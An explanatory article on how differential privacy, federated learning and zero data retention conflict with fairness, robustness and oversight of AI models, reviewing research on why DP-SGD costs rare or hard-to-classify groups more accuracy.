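# When privacy protections degrade the fairness, robustness or oversight of AI models

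## What do these privacy protections do, and what do the other safeguards need?

Privacy protections for AI systems limit what anyone can learn about a single person, device or conversation, whether from a trained model or from the company that runs it. These protections can also make it harder for developers to ensure that their models work equally well for different groups, withstand tampering and stay open to inspection. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training still reached 97% accuracy on the 8s, but training with a standard privacy method reached only 77%. Accuracy on the digit 2, which had plenty of training images, fell from 99% to 98%.

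### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee about a randomised procedure, which may be anything from a survey tally to the training of a neural network. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output only slightly. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the form now common in machine learning. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

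$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be below one divided by the number of records.

For example, a pollster who wants to know how many people use illegal drugs can ask each respondent to flip a coin in secret. If it lands heads, the respondent tells the truth. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then answers "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25%. The ratio is 3, or about e^1.1, so the survey has ε ≈ 1.1 with δ = 0. A single "yes" proves little about the person who gave it, but the pollster can still estimate the overall rate. If 400 out of 1,000 respondents answer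 "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. That leaves about 150 "yes" answers from the roughly 500 respondents whose first flip was heads, which gives an estimated rate of 30%.

At ε = 1 (and δ = 0), the factor in the formula is e, about 2.72, so no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a given person's record as without it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains this as a limit on guessing, where taking part changes an attacker's odds of being right by at most that factor. If an attacker knows every other record and thinks it 50% likely that the target is in the data, their estimate after seeing the output must fall between 27% and 73%. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted calculates that at ε = 5 an attacker's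 estimate can rise from 10% to 94%.

Practitioners nevertheless accept values of that size for neural networks. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and warn that above 10 the guarantee alone is not enough evidence that the data is anonymous. The middle tier looks loose, since e^10 is about 22,000. They defend it partly on empirical grounds, because even a large ε can go with a substantial fall in how much a model memorises. The formula describes the worst case, and actual attackers usually know less and do worse.

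When comparing published values of ε, it matters what counts as a record, which may be one training example, a stretch of text, or everything a user ever contributed. If a user supplied a hundred examples and the guarantee is ε = 1 per example, the bound for that user is ε = 100, which is no meaningful guarantee. DP limits what leaks through the finished model, but it does not stop the developer from reading the training data. Ponomareva and colleagues stress that consent and restrictions on access are separate matters.

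### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient (a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change with each of its parameters), and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with DP, alters this step. In the version that Abadi and colleagues introduced, the program does the following:

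1. It draws a random sample of about L examples and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one. Ordinary training needs only the average.
2. It clips each gradient, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and C is a limit fixed in advance. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged.
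3. It sums the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. It divides by L and updates the parameters from θ to θ − η g̃, where g̃ is the noisy average and η is the learning rate.

Clipping prevents any single example from shifting the sum of the gradients by more than C, so noise in proportion to C can mask whether that example was included. Both operations also harm small groups more, which explains the lost accuracy on the 8s.

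Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and the calculated total depends on how tight a bound researchers can prove. For a run of 10,000 steps that samples 1% of the data each time, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same run, so some of the progress in private training has come from tighter proofs.

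The loss of accuracy can still be severe. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an image classifier that reached 76.8% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark with ordinary training. With private training and no extra data, the best result they knew of in 2023 for the same model was 32.4% at ε = 8. They also argue that enough data and computation can close most of a gap like this.

### Federated learning, secure aggregation and zero data retention

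DP protects people from whoever sees the model. Other protections keep data away from the company that trains or runs it.

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes the process. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data, and uses the average as the model for the next round. To add DP, a developer can clip each client's whole update and add noise to the aggregate, so that the guarantee covers everything a user contributed.

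An update alone can reveal a lot about a user. In a keyboard model, some parameters may change only when the user types a particular word, so the changed parameters reveal which of those words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and proposes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides each client's update from the server and reveals only the sum. The server can still learn that someone in the group typed the word, but not who.

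Google has since changed the arrangement for its keyboard, Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the data, and only inside trusted execution environments, which are server hardware designed to hide its contents even from the operator. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they define the term by clients' control over their data and its uses, regardless of where the computation happens.

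Zero data retention (ZDR) protects people who use a finished model. The provider commits not to store prompts or responses after processing a request, which hides past conversations from its staff and from anyone who later gains access to its records.

### What fairness, robustness and oversight require

The fairness measures used here compare a model's results across groups. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups of people or classes of data. In the digit experiment, it was 2 points without DP and 21 points with it. When DP reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, as it did in that experiment, the effect is called the disparate impact of DP. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, measure several other differences between groups. Demographic parity holds when the model gives a favourable prediction to the same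 share of each group. Equalised odds holds when the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates, and Demelius and colleagues report the larger of the differences in these two rates as the violation.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants would repay, and the model approves 45 of them and 5 who would not. In group B, 20 would repay, and the model approves 10 of them and nobody else.

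| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Good applicants refused (false negative rate) | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Bad applicants approved (false positive rate) | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but a creditworthy applicant from group B is five times as likely to be refused. To find this out, the lender needs to know each applicant's group and, to calculate the two error rates, who would have repaid.

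Robustness covers attacks on a model's training and attacks on the trained model. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data or updates, before or during training, to change what the model learns. A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. For instance, a face recogniser might admit anybody wearing a certain pair of glasses. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the trained model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Federated learning is an obvious target for poisoning because the server has to accept updates computed on devices it does not control. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the problems a real deployment would face, but left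 them outside the scope of their paper.

Oversight means finding out how people use a model and how it behaves once deployed. It includes monitoring for misuse or misbehaviour as requests arrive, investigating incidents afterwards, and having outsiders audit the provider's claims. A request may look harmless on its own but suspicious alongside others, so cross-request monitoring examines many requests together and needs some record of earlier ones.

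In 2026 this need conflicted with ZDR. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began keeping prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default on two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The change affected organisations with ZDR arrangements; Anthropic was already retaining conversations on its consumer plans. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic's rival OpenAI was testing a system in August to spot misuse across related interactions while leaving ZDR in place.

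### Where the aims conflict and where they coincide

In all these conflicts, privacy protections limit what anyone can learn about an individual case, but the other safeguards require some information about individual cases. The case may be a person in a small group, a client that sends a poisoned update, or a customer who spreads an attack over many requests.

The DP formula shows why patterns that appear in only a few records are hard to learn. If two datasets differ in k records instead of one, the bound (with δ = 0) loosens from e^ε to e^(kε). A DP model can therefore learn a pattern that thousands of records share, but at a small ε it can learn very little from one that appears in three or four. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of this research, describes how this conflicts with fairness: a fair model has to give each example from a minority group more weight, but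 DP has to limit that weight because extra influence exposes the person behind the example.

Ferry and colleagues also summarise a proof that if a training procedure satisfies DP with δ = 0 and never produces an unfair model, it can produce only models that give everyone the same answer. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, and each change can shrink the probability of a given model only by a bounded factor, never to zero. So if the procedure might produce a model from one dataset, it might produce that model from any dataset. Any model that treats people differently will be unfair on some dataset, so the procedure must never produce it from any dataset. The theorem applies only to a guarantee of fairness with no exceptions on any possible data. Ferry and colleagues describe other DP methods that are approximately fair with high probability, which is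 all most developers would ask for.

Secure aggregation and ZDR restrict what the operator can look at, without changing the model's training arithmetic. A developer that trains with DP-SGD on data it holds can at least measure the accuracy gap, even if closing it is hard. With secure aggregation, however, the server receives only sums of client updates, so the operator may be unable to tell which client is attacking.

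Sometimes privacy and the other aims align, since a model that memorises less has less to leak. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with one billion parameters entirely under DP, with ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They gave it 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the original text. They detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP showed some. The guarantee is weaker for a document that spans several sequences or appears more than once, and the test detects only near-verbatim copying. Training under DP also greatly reduced performance. The model answered 11% of questions correctly on the TriviaQA benchmark, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and overall it performed about as well as non-private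 models from five years earlier.

Better engineering can reduce that drawback. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, Daly and colleagues found that a Gboard model trained in their new system matched the existing one on typing speed and other usability measures, with a privacy budget a third the size. Collecting the uploads before training let the server spread each device's contributions evenly, so it needed less noise for the same guarantee.

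DP can also improve fairness. Members of small groups are often easier to identify in a membership inference attack, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Ferry and colleagues report that forcing a model to fit these groups as well as others can expose them further. DP caps the risk for everyone, which also caps the difference in risk between groups. But making that difference small often requires a very tight privacy budget, which lowers accuracy.

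## Why does differential privacy cost some groups more accuracy than others?

DP-SGD clips every example's gradient to the same limit and adds the same amount of noise regardless of group. Some groups still lose more accuracy than others because clipping has a greater effect on groups with large gradients, and noise has a greater effect on groups with few examples.

### The first evidence

Besides the handwritten digits, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested four kinds of data. They trained models with and without DP and compared the models' accuracy on each group.

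In the main test on faces, a model learned to classify gender from 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. This evidence is limited, because the 5,000 test images had the same proportions and so included only about 80 of darker-skinned people. The two groups of photographs also came from different collections, so skin colour was not the only difference. In a second test, on age classification, the researchers divided people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The groups for which the model trained without DP was least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy under DP.

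For text, the researchers trained models to label tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Because private training was very slow on the original task, they made it easier by giving about 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. Every model learned the larger set almost perfectly. On the smaller set, the private models (at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99) lost much more accuracy than the ordinary one. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a private model can fail to learn even an obvious clue when it is rare.

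The third dataset had 60,000 photographs of plants and animals in eight classes, from 20,574 birds down to 1,119 ray-finned fish. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did much worse on the smaller ones. Reptiles were fairly rare, but both models still classified them well. Private training took about four days, compared with eight hours for ordinary training, so the researchers completed it with only one combination of settings.

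The last task used federated learning to train a model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with clipping and noise applied to each user's whole update. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 18.3% without DP to just over 18% with it. Predictions got worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, stayed about the same for users with large vocabularies, and got much better for users with very small ones. The private model tended to predict extremely common words. Many of the users with very small vocabularies posted mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that was trivial to guess, so much of these users' measured gain came from how the data was prepared. The privacy guarantee was weaker than in the other tests, with ε above 10.

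### What clipping and noise do to a rare group

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked for the cause in a digit classifier, where differential privacy (at ε = 6.23) had cut accuracy on the rare 8s from 97% to 77%. They tested clipping and noise separately. Either one alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, to 93%, compared with 20 points for both together.

The training set had 54,649 images and each batch had 256, so an average batch contained about 2.3 images of an 8 and 28 of a 2. The clipping limit was 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every coordinate, and therefore along any single direction. Suppose that the gradients within each class all point the same way, which is the best case for the 8s, and that each 8 has a gradient of length 12 and each 2 a gradient of length 3. These lengths are illustrative but close to the class averages early in a run without clipping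 or noise.

| | Digit 8 | Digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the batch | 2.3 | 28 |
| Length of each gradient | 12 | 3 |
| Sum before clipping | 28 | 84 |
| Sum after clipping to length 1 | 2.3 | 28 |
| Clipped sum divided by the noise (0.8) | 2.9 | 35 |

Clipping reduces the 8s' influence on the update from a third of the 2s' influence to a twelfth. The 8s' remaining signal is only about 3 times the noise, compared with 35 times for the 2s.

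Ordinary training partly corrects itself. If the model does badly on the 8s, their gradients grow and change the model more at the next update. In the run with noise alone, the 8s' gradients stayed above 20, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think was enough to overcome the noise. In the run with clipping alone, each update from the 8s was small, but these updates could still build up in parts of the model that the other digits did not affect. With both operations, the 8s' gradients could neither overcome the noise nor build up in this way. Their average gradient climbed to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, a sign that the model was far from fitting the 8s, but clipping limited each 8's gradient to a length of 1.

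Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it, but they used more of the privacy budget, and overall accuracy still fell. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the model could not learn it at any ε below 10.

Other researchers have found even larger losses in near-copies of this experiment. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020), accuracy on the 8s fell from 93% to 25% at ε = 6.55. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported for this dataset, but its size depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Demelius and colleagues cite later work in which tuning the settings for DP could remove the disparate impact.

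### Why a group's size does not settle the matter

Xu and colleagues also trained models to predict income from two census datasets, and the results do not fit a simple story about minorities.

| Dataset and group | Records | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7.4 points |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 2.8 points |
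| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15.3 points |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 4.7 points |

In the Adult data, men were the majority and lost more accuracy than women under differential privacy (DP). Men also lost more in the Dutch data, where the two groups were almost equal in size. On the Dutch data, the model trained without DP was about 3 points more accurate for men, while the model trained with DP was 8 points more accurate for women.

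What the losing groups had in common was long gradients. Xu and colleagues show why with a bound on the error that DP adds to a group's average gradient in one batch. For group k, with b_k examples in the batch and gradients gᵢ,

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{b_k}\frac{C}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i=1}^{b_k}\max(0,\,|g_i|-C)$$

The first term comes from the noise. To keep the math simple, the analysis uses a slightly different kind of noise from DP-SGD's, and ε here covers a single step. The second term is the average length that clipping removes. A small b_k makes the first term larger, but the second is an average, so a group's size affects it only if that size changes the gradients. With the illustrative digits and a noise scale of 0.8, the 8s have an error of up to 0.35 from noise and 11 from clipping, while the 2s have 0.03 and 2. Raising the clipping limit C would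 reduce the second term but add more noise.

Rare groups can produce large gradients because the model takes longer to learn a group it seldom sees. Groups that are hard to classify can produce them too. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, point to "confusable" groups, whose features closely resemble those of other groups. Both causes were present in the digit experiment, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the 8 as the rare digit after finding that the ordinary model misclassified it most often, confusing it with 9 and 3.

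In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) used 11 attributes, such as hair colour, to divide the people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, into many small subpopulations. They then repeated the exercise with a different set of 11 attributes. The two divisions had very similar distributions of subpopulation sizes, but private training greatly widened the accuracy gap for the small subpopulations in the first division and not in the second. They leave the reason open. A developer who checks only the smallest groups could miss the ones that DP harms most.

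### Examples near the decision boundary

The bound above measures errors in gradients, but what matters to users is how much worse the model becomes. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, estimate the extra loss that each step of DP-SGD causes for a group, where loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They split it into a part from clipping and a part from noise. For group a, the noise part is approximately

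$$R_a^{\text{noise}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 C^2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$$

Here η is the learning rate, Cσ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Tr(H_a) is the curvature of the group's loss, summed over all the model's parameters. Where the loss has a constant slope, the increases and decreases caused by random noise cancel on average. At the bottom of a valley, noise in either direction raises the loss, and steeper sides make the increase larger.

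For a simple linear classifier, an example's curvature is proportional to the squared length of its input multiplied by 1 − Σf_k², where f_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. If the model is split 50–50 between two classes, the last factor is 0.5. If it gives one class 99%, the factor is about 0.02, or 25 times smaller. An example with a near-even split lies close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, so a small random shift in the model can change its classification. A group with many such examples loses more accuracy to the noise, even if the group is large.

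The length of the input vector also affects clipping, because in a linear classifier the gradient grows in proportion to it. Records with unusually large values therefore tend to lose accuracy from both clipping and added noise. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, a group's relative size did not seem to be a main factor. Their formal condition for when clipping harms one group more than another assumes a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks generally don't have a convex loss.

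### Clipping changes the direction of the update

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping's effect on the length of an update should be distinguished from its effect on the direction. In the digit example, suppose the 2s pull the model east and the 8s pull it north. Before clipping, the pulls are 84 and 28, so the update points about 18 degrees north of east. After clipping, they are 28 and 2.3, and it points only 5 degrees north of east. A higher learning rate could make up for the shorter length, but no learning rate can undo the turn away from north, the direction that helps the 8s.

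Esipova and colleagues compared these two errors by training two models without noise. The first model's updates had the correct direction but the clipped length, and the second's had the correct length but the clipped direction. The first model was 93.5% accurate on the rare 8s and the second 84.1%. The difference was much smaller on the 2s, at 99.0% and 96.8%. The researchers conclude that the error in direction, which they call misalignment, is the most significant cause of differential privacy's disparate impact, because clipping turns the updates away from the same groups step after step, while random noise tends to cancel out.

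The experiment is good evidence that direction matters more than length, but weaker evidence that noise matters little, since neither model had any. Under Tran and colleagues' formula, noise raises the loss on average wherever the loss curves upwards, even if the noise itself averages zero. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's runs, most of the damage appeared only when they combined noise with clipping. A reasonable interpretation is that misalignment weakens a group's signal and noise then makes that signal harder to use.

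On the Adult data, Esipova and colleagues found that Tran and colleagues' condition for harm from clipping missed a group that was losing more accuracy, while their own condition, based on angles, closely tracked the difference caused by misalignment. Their proof assumes convexity, but the digit experiment does not depend on that assumption.

### Is this a limit of DP-SGD or of privacy itself?

These explanations all concern one training method. Sanyal and colleagues ask whether any differentially private method could avoid the problem. They study long-tailed data, in which a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare. Each subpopulation has one correct label, and their main result assumes that learning one subpopulation's label gives no information about another's.

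For the proof, suppose a rare subpopulation appears ℓ times in the training data, and its label is equally likely to be A or B. Compare two datasets that are identical except that these ℓ records have label A in one and label B in the other. They differ in ℓ records, so the DP bound (with δ = 0) is e^(ℓε). If the model answers A with probability q on the first dataset, it must answer A with probability at least qe^(−ℓε) on the second, where A is wrong. For the model to be right with probability q on both datasets, q can be at most 1 − qe^(−ℓε), which rearranges to

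$$q \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell\varepsilon}}$$

This gives the following ceilings on accuracy:

| Privacy budget | Seen once | Seen 5 times | Seen 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 99% |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 3 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple algorithm that flips each training label with probability 0.475, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. A subpopulation that appears five times in the training data gets the wrong label about 45% of the time, compared with at most 5% for one that appears more than 6,000 times. Average accuracy can still be very high if most people belong to the common subpopulations.

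They also prove a more dramatic theorem about private algorithms that make no mistakes on any subpopulation seen more than once. For ε below about 1.1, there are datasets on which these algorithms have an overall error of at most 2.5% and an error on rare subpopulations at least 50 percentage points higher. But the example in the proof has ten rare subpopulations for every training record, so most of them never appear in the training data, and a model without DP would fail on them too. The ceiling above isolates the effect of privacy better.

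The ceiling matters mainly when privacy is strong and a group has very few examples. It has no practical effect with 500 training images of the digit 8 at ε = 6.23, so it cannot explain why accuracy on 8s fell to 77%. That loss came from the way DP-SGD used the images. Real groups also share features, although the theory assumes they don't. For example, a model can learn something about 8s from the curves in 3s and 9s. The theory fits isolated facts better, such as the spelling of an unusual surname.

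Sanyal and colleagues ran experiments on photographs, using neural networks, and on law school records, using random forests. In both, they found that the accuracy gap grew as ε fell, as long as the model remained accurate overall. At very small ε the gap shrank again because the model became inaccurate for the majority too.

### How the causes combine in a small neural network

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, bring rarity, clipping and noise into one formula, without assuming that the loss is convex. They analyse a small image classifier with two classes, each containing a common and a rare subgroup. Every image has two patches. One contains the feature that identifies its subgroup, and the other contains random background. With constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ that the theory leaves unspecified, a subgroup's loss after T steps is, with high probability, at most

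$$e^{-c_1\Lambda\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2T/m}\,L_0 \;+\; \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{n}\,\gamma\Lambda} \;+\; \frac{c_3\,m}{\Lambda\gamma F}$$

Here L₀ is the loss at the start, n is the number of training examples and m is the number of neurons for each class. The other symbols describe the subgroup:

- γ is its share of the training data.
- ‖u‖ is the strength of its feature.
- F = ‖u‖/σₙ is its feature-to-noise ratio, where σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise.
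- Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d) is its clipping factor, where σₚ is the strength of the background and d is the number of values in a patch. A smaller Λ means heavier clipping.

The first term is what the model has not yet learned. It shrinks with training, but more slowly for subgroups that are rare or heavily clipped. The second is the ordinary error from a limited sample, and it falls as the dataset grows. The third comes from the privacy noise and does not disappear with more training. For a fixed privacy budget, the noise in each step has to grow with √T, so a longer run reduces the first term but increases the third. This fits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's finding that extra training did not fix the model's poor accuracy on the 8s.

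Substituting the definitions of Λ and F turns the third term into

$$\frac{c_3\,m\,\sigma_n}{\gamma C}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_p\sqrt d}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

In this form, halving a subgroup's share doubles its privacy error. A faint feature increases the error too, but what counts is how faint it is relative to the background. Xu and Chen ran a test on artificial data with σₚ√d = 2, and the formula gives these relative values for its four subgroups:

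| Subgroup | Feature strength | Share of data | Relative privacy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| Class 1, rare | 2 | 22% | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common | 1.5 | 22% | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare | 0.5 | 11% | 13 |

The measured losses followed the same pattern. They were lower for subgroups with stronger features, and the differences widened as the noise increased. Feature strength and subgroup share mostly fell together, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

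Xu and Chen trained models on real handwritten digits at ε = 3, varying the number of images of the digit 5 while keeping 3,000 of each other digit. Accuracy on the 5s was 97% with 3,000 images, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. They don't report the same tests without DP, so some of this decline may come from having less data. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, which does not prove that the loss must rise with the noise, but they also prove a lower limit on the expected loss that does rise with it. Both limits apply to a much simpler network than those in commercial use, trained with batches that make up a fixed fraction of the dataset.

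The theory also predicts differences within a single class. The private digit model made more of its mistakes on badly written digits, whose features are harder to recognise. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that the limit on test error rises faster with privacy noise for unusual examples than for typical ones. In the same analysis, training on more atypical data no longer improves test accuracy under DP-SGD, so collecting more unusual examples may not be enough to help an unusual group.

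## Does the accuracy gap persist when private training is done well?

Before training a neural network, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Many of the experiments that found a disparate impact of differential privacy (DP) reused an ordinary model's settings for the private one, even though clipping and noise change which settings work well. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, de Oliveira and colleagues (2023) argued that reusing settings causes much of the disparity. They compared an ordinary model, a private model with the same settings, and a private model tuned separately. They concluded that DP-SGD need not have a disparate impact if developers tune the private model separately.

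If that is right, the remedy requires little more than computing time. But Demelius and colleagues reanalysed the published results and found weaker support for this claim. De Oliveira and colleagues had measured performance by AUC-ROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, while most earlier work used accuracy. With reused settings, DP had significantly widened the AUC gap between groups on only two of their five datasets, so there was little to repair on the other three. Tuning brought the gap back to the ordinary model's level on one of the two, a set of census records on income, but did not improve it on the other, the Adult income data.

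### A new test on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues then ran their own experiments on six datasets at ε = 5. Four are tables of personal records, from which the models had to predict income (Adult), bar exam results (LSAC), re-arrest (Compas) and employment (ACSEmployment). The researchers compared women with men in the first three, and people who have difficulty seeing, about 2% of the records, with everyone else in the fourth. In CelebA, the models classified gender, and the researchers compared people with and without eyeglasses. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they removed about 90% of the 8s and compared the 8s with the 2s.

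They tried all 384 combinations of settings for the private model on the three smaller tables, and 150 random combinations on the other datasets. They trained each chosen model five times and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. When they reused settings for the private model, they still chose the best of three clipping limits, so the comparison did not depend on a badly chosen limit.

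The table shows where DP with reused settings made a gap between groups significantly worse, and what happened to that gap after tuning. "Removed" means the tuned private model did about as well as the ordinary model or better. "Narrowed" means tuning helped but left a gap larger than the ordinary model's. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and AUC-PR summarizes precision at different cut-offs.

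| Gap in | Adult | LSAC | Compas | ACSEmployment | CelebA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Narrowed | Not worse | Removed | Not worse | Remained | Remained |
| Approval rate | Removed | Not worse | Not worse | Remained | Not worse | Not applicable |
| Equalised odds | Removed | Not worse | Not worse | Remained | Remained | Not applicable |
| Precision | Not worse | Not worse | Undefined | Not worse | Not worse | Remained |
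| AUC-ROC | Not worse | Not worse | Removed | Remained | Narrowed | Remained |
| AUC-PR | Not worse | Removed | Removed | Remained | Narrowed | Narrowed |

DP made 19 of the 33 measurable gaps worse. Tuning removed six of these, narrowed four and did not reduce the other nine. Demelius and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so chance could explain one or two of the 19, but not most of them. The experiments do not exactly replicate the 2023 study, which divided people into finer groups by race and sex, but they are still good evidence that tuning helps on some data and is not reliable in general.

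The sizes of the accuracy gaps vary much more than the table suggests. These are the results for the four datasets where DP widened the accuracy gap:

| Dataset | Accuracy: no DP | Accuracy: DP, reused settings | Accuracy: DP, tuned | Gap: no DP | Gap: DP, reused settings | Gap: DP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 11.3 points | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Compas | 65.3% | 54.6% | 64.8% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
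| CelebA | 96.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | 97.8% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

On the Adult dataset, the effect of DP on the accuracy gap was statistically significant but less than one percentage point, and the gap was already 11 points without DP. On MNIST the effect was very large, and tuning for accuracy did not reduce it.

The Compas results support de Oliveira and colleagues' view most strongly. With reused settings, the private model was right 54.6% of the time on data where 52% of people were not re-arrested, so it had learned very little. Because it gave most people the same prediction, the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions fell from 26 points to 5. Tuning restored the accuracy and brought that difference back to 27 points. Anyone who judged the models by demographic parity alone would therefore have preferred the untuned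 private model, despite its low accuracy.

On the employment data, DP reduced overall accuracy by about 0.1 points, and the accuracy gap stayed below 1 point. But a developer who compared only accuracy would have missed that the equalised odds violation rose from 42 points to 48, and that tuning did not bring it down.

Across all combinations of settings, the more accurate private models usually also had smaller accuracy gaps. Demelius and colleagues therefore expect little extra benefit from tuning for fairness as well as accuracy. They recommend tuning the private model directly because reused settings gave erratic results. They also found that tuning only the clipping limit was not enough.

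### The privacy that tuning spends

Every trial run trains on the private data, so choosing settings based on their results can reveal something about the records. The ε = 5 in these experiments covers a single training run, not the search for the best settings. Under the simplest accounting rule, which adds up the privacy budgets of all the runs, trying 384 combinations at ε = 5 would give a total of ε = 1,920, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

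Some methods of searching for training settings, such as private random search, have a much lower provable privacy loss, but they do not yet fit well with common practices like cross-validation. The real leakage may also be small. Demelius and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiang and colleagues that found hardly any leakage under practical conditions, where the attacker cannot interfere with how the developer compares training runs. Reusing the settings of a non-private model does not avoid the problem, because somebody chose them by training on the same records without protection. A developer can avoid the privacy loss from tuning by using similar public data, if any exists.

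### Giving each group its own clipping limit

Other researchers have changed the training method itself. Xu and colleagues proposed DPSGD-F, which raises the clipping limit for groups whose gradients are often too long. At each step, the program counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base limit C₀. It adds noise to these counts to keep them private, then gives group k the limit

$$C_k = C_0\left(1+\frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right)$$

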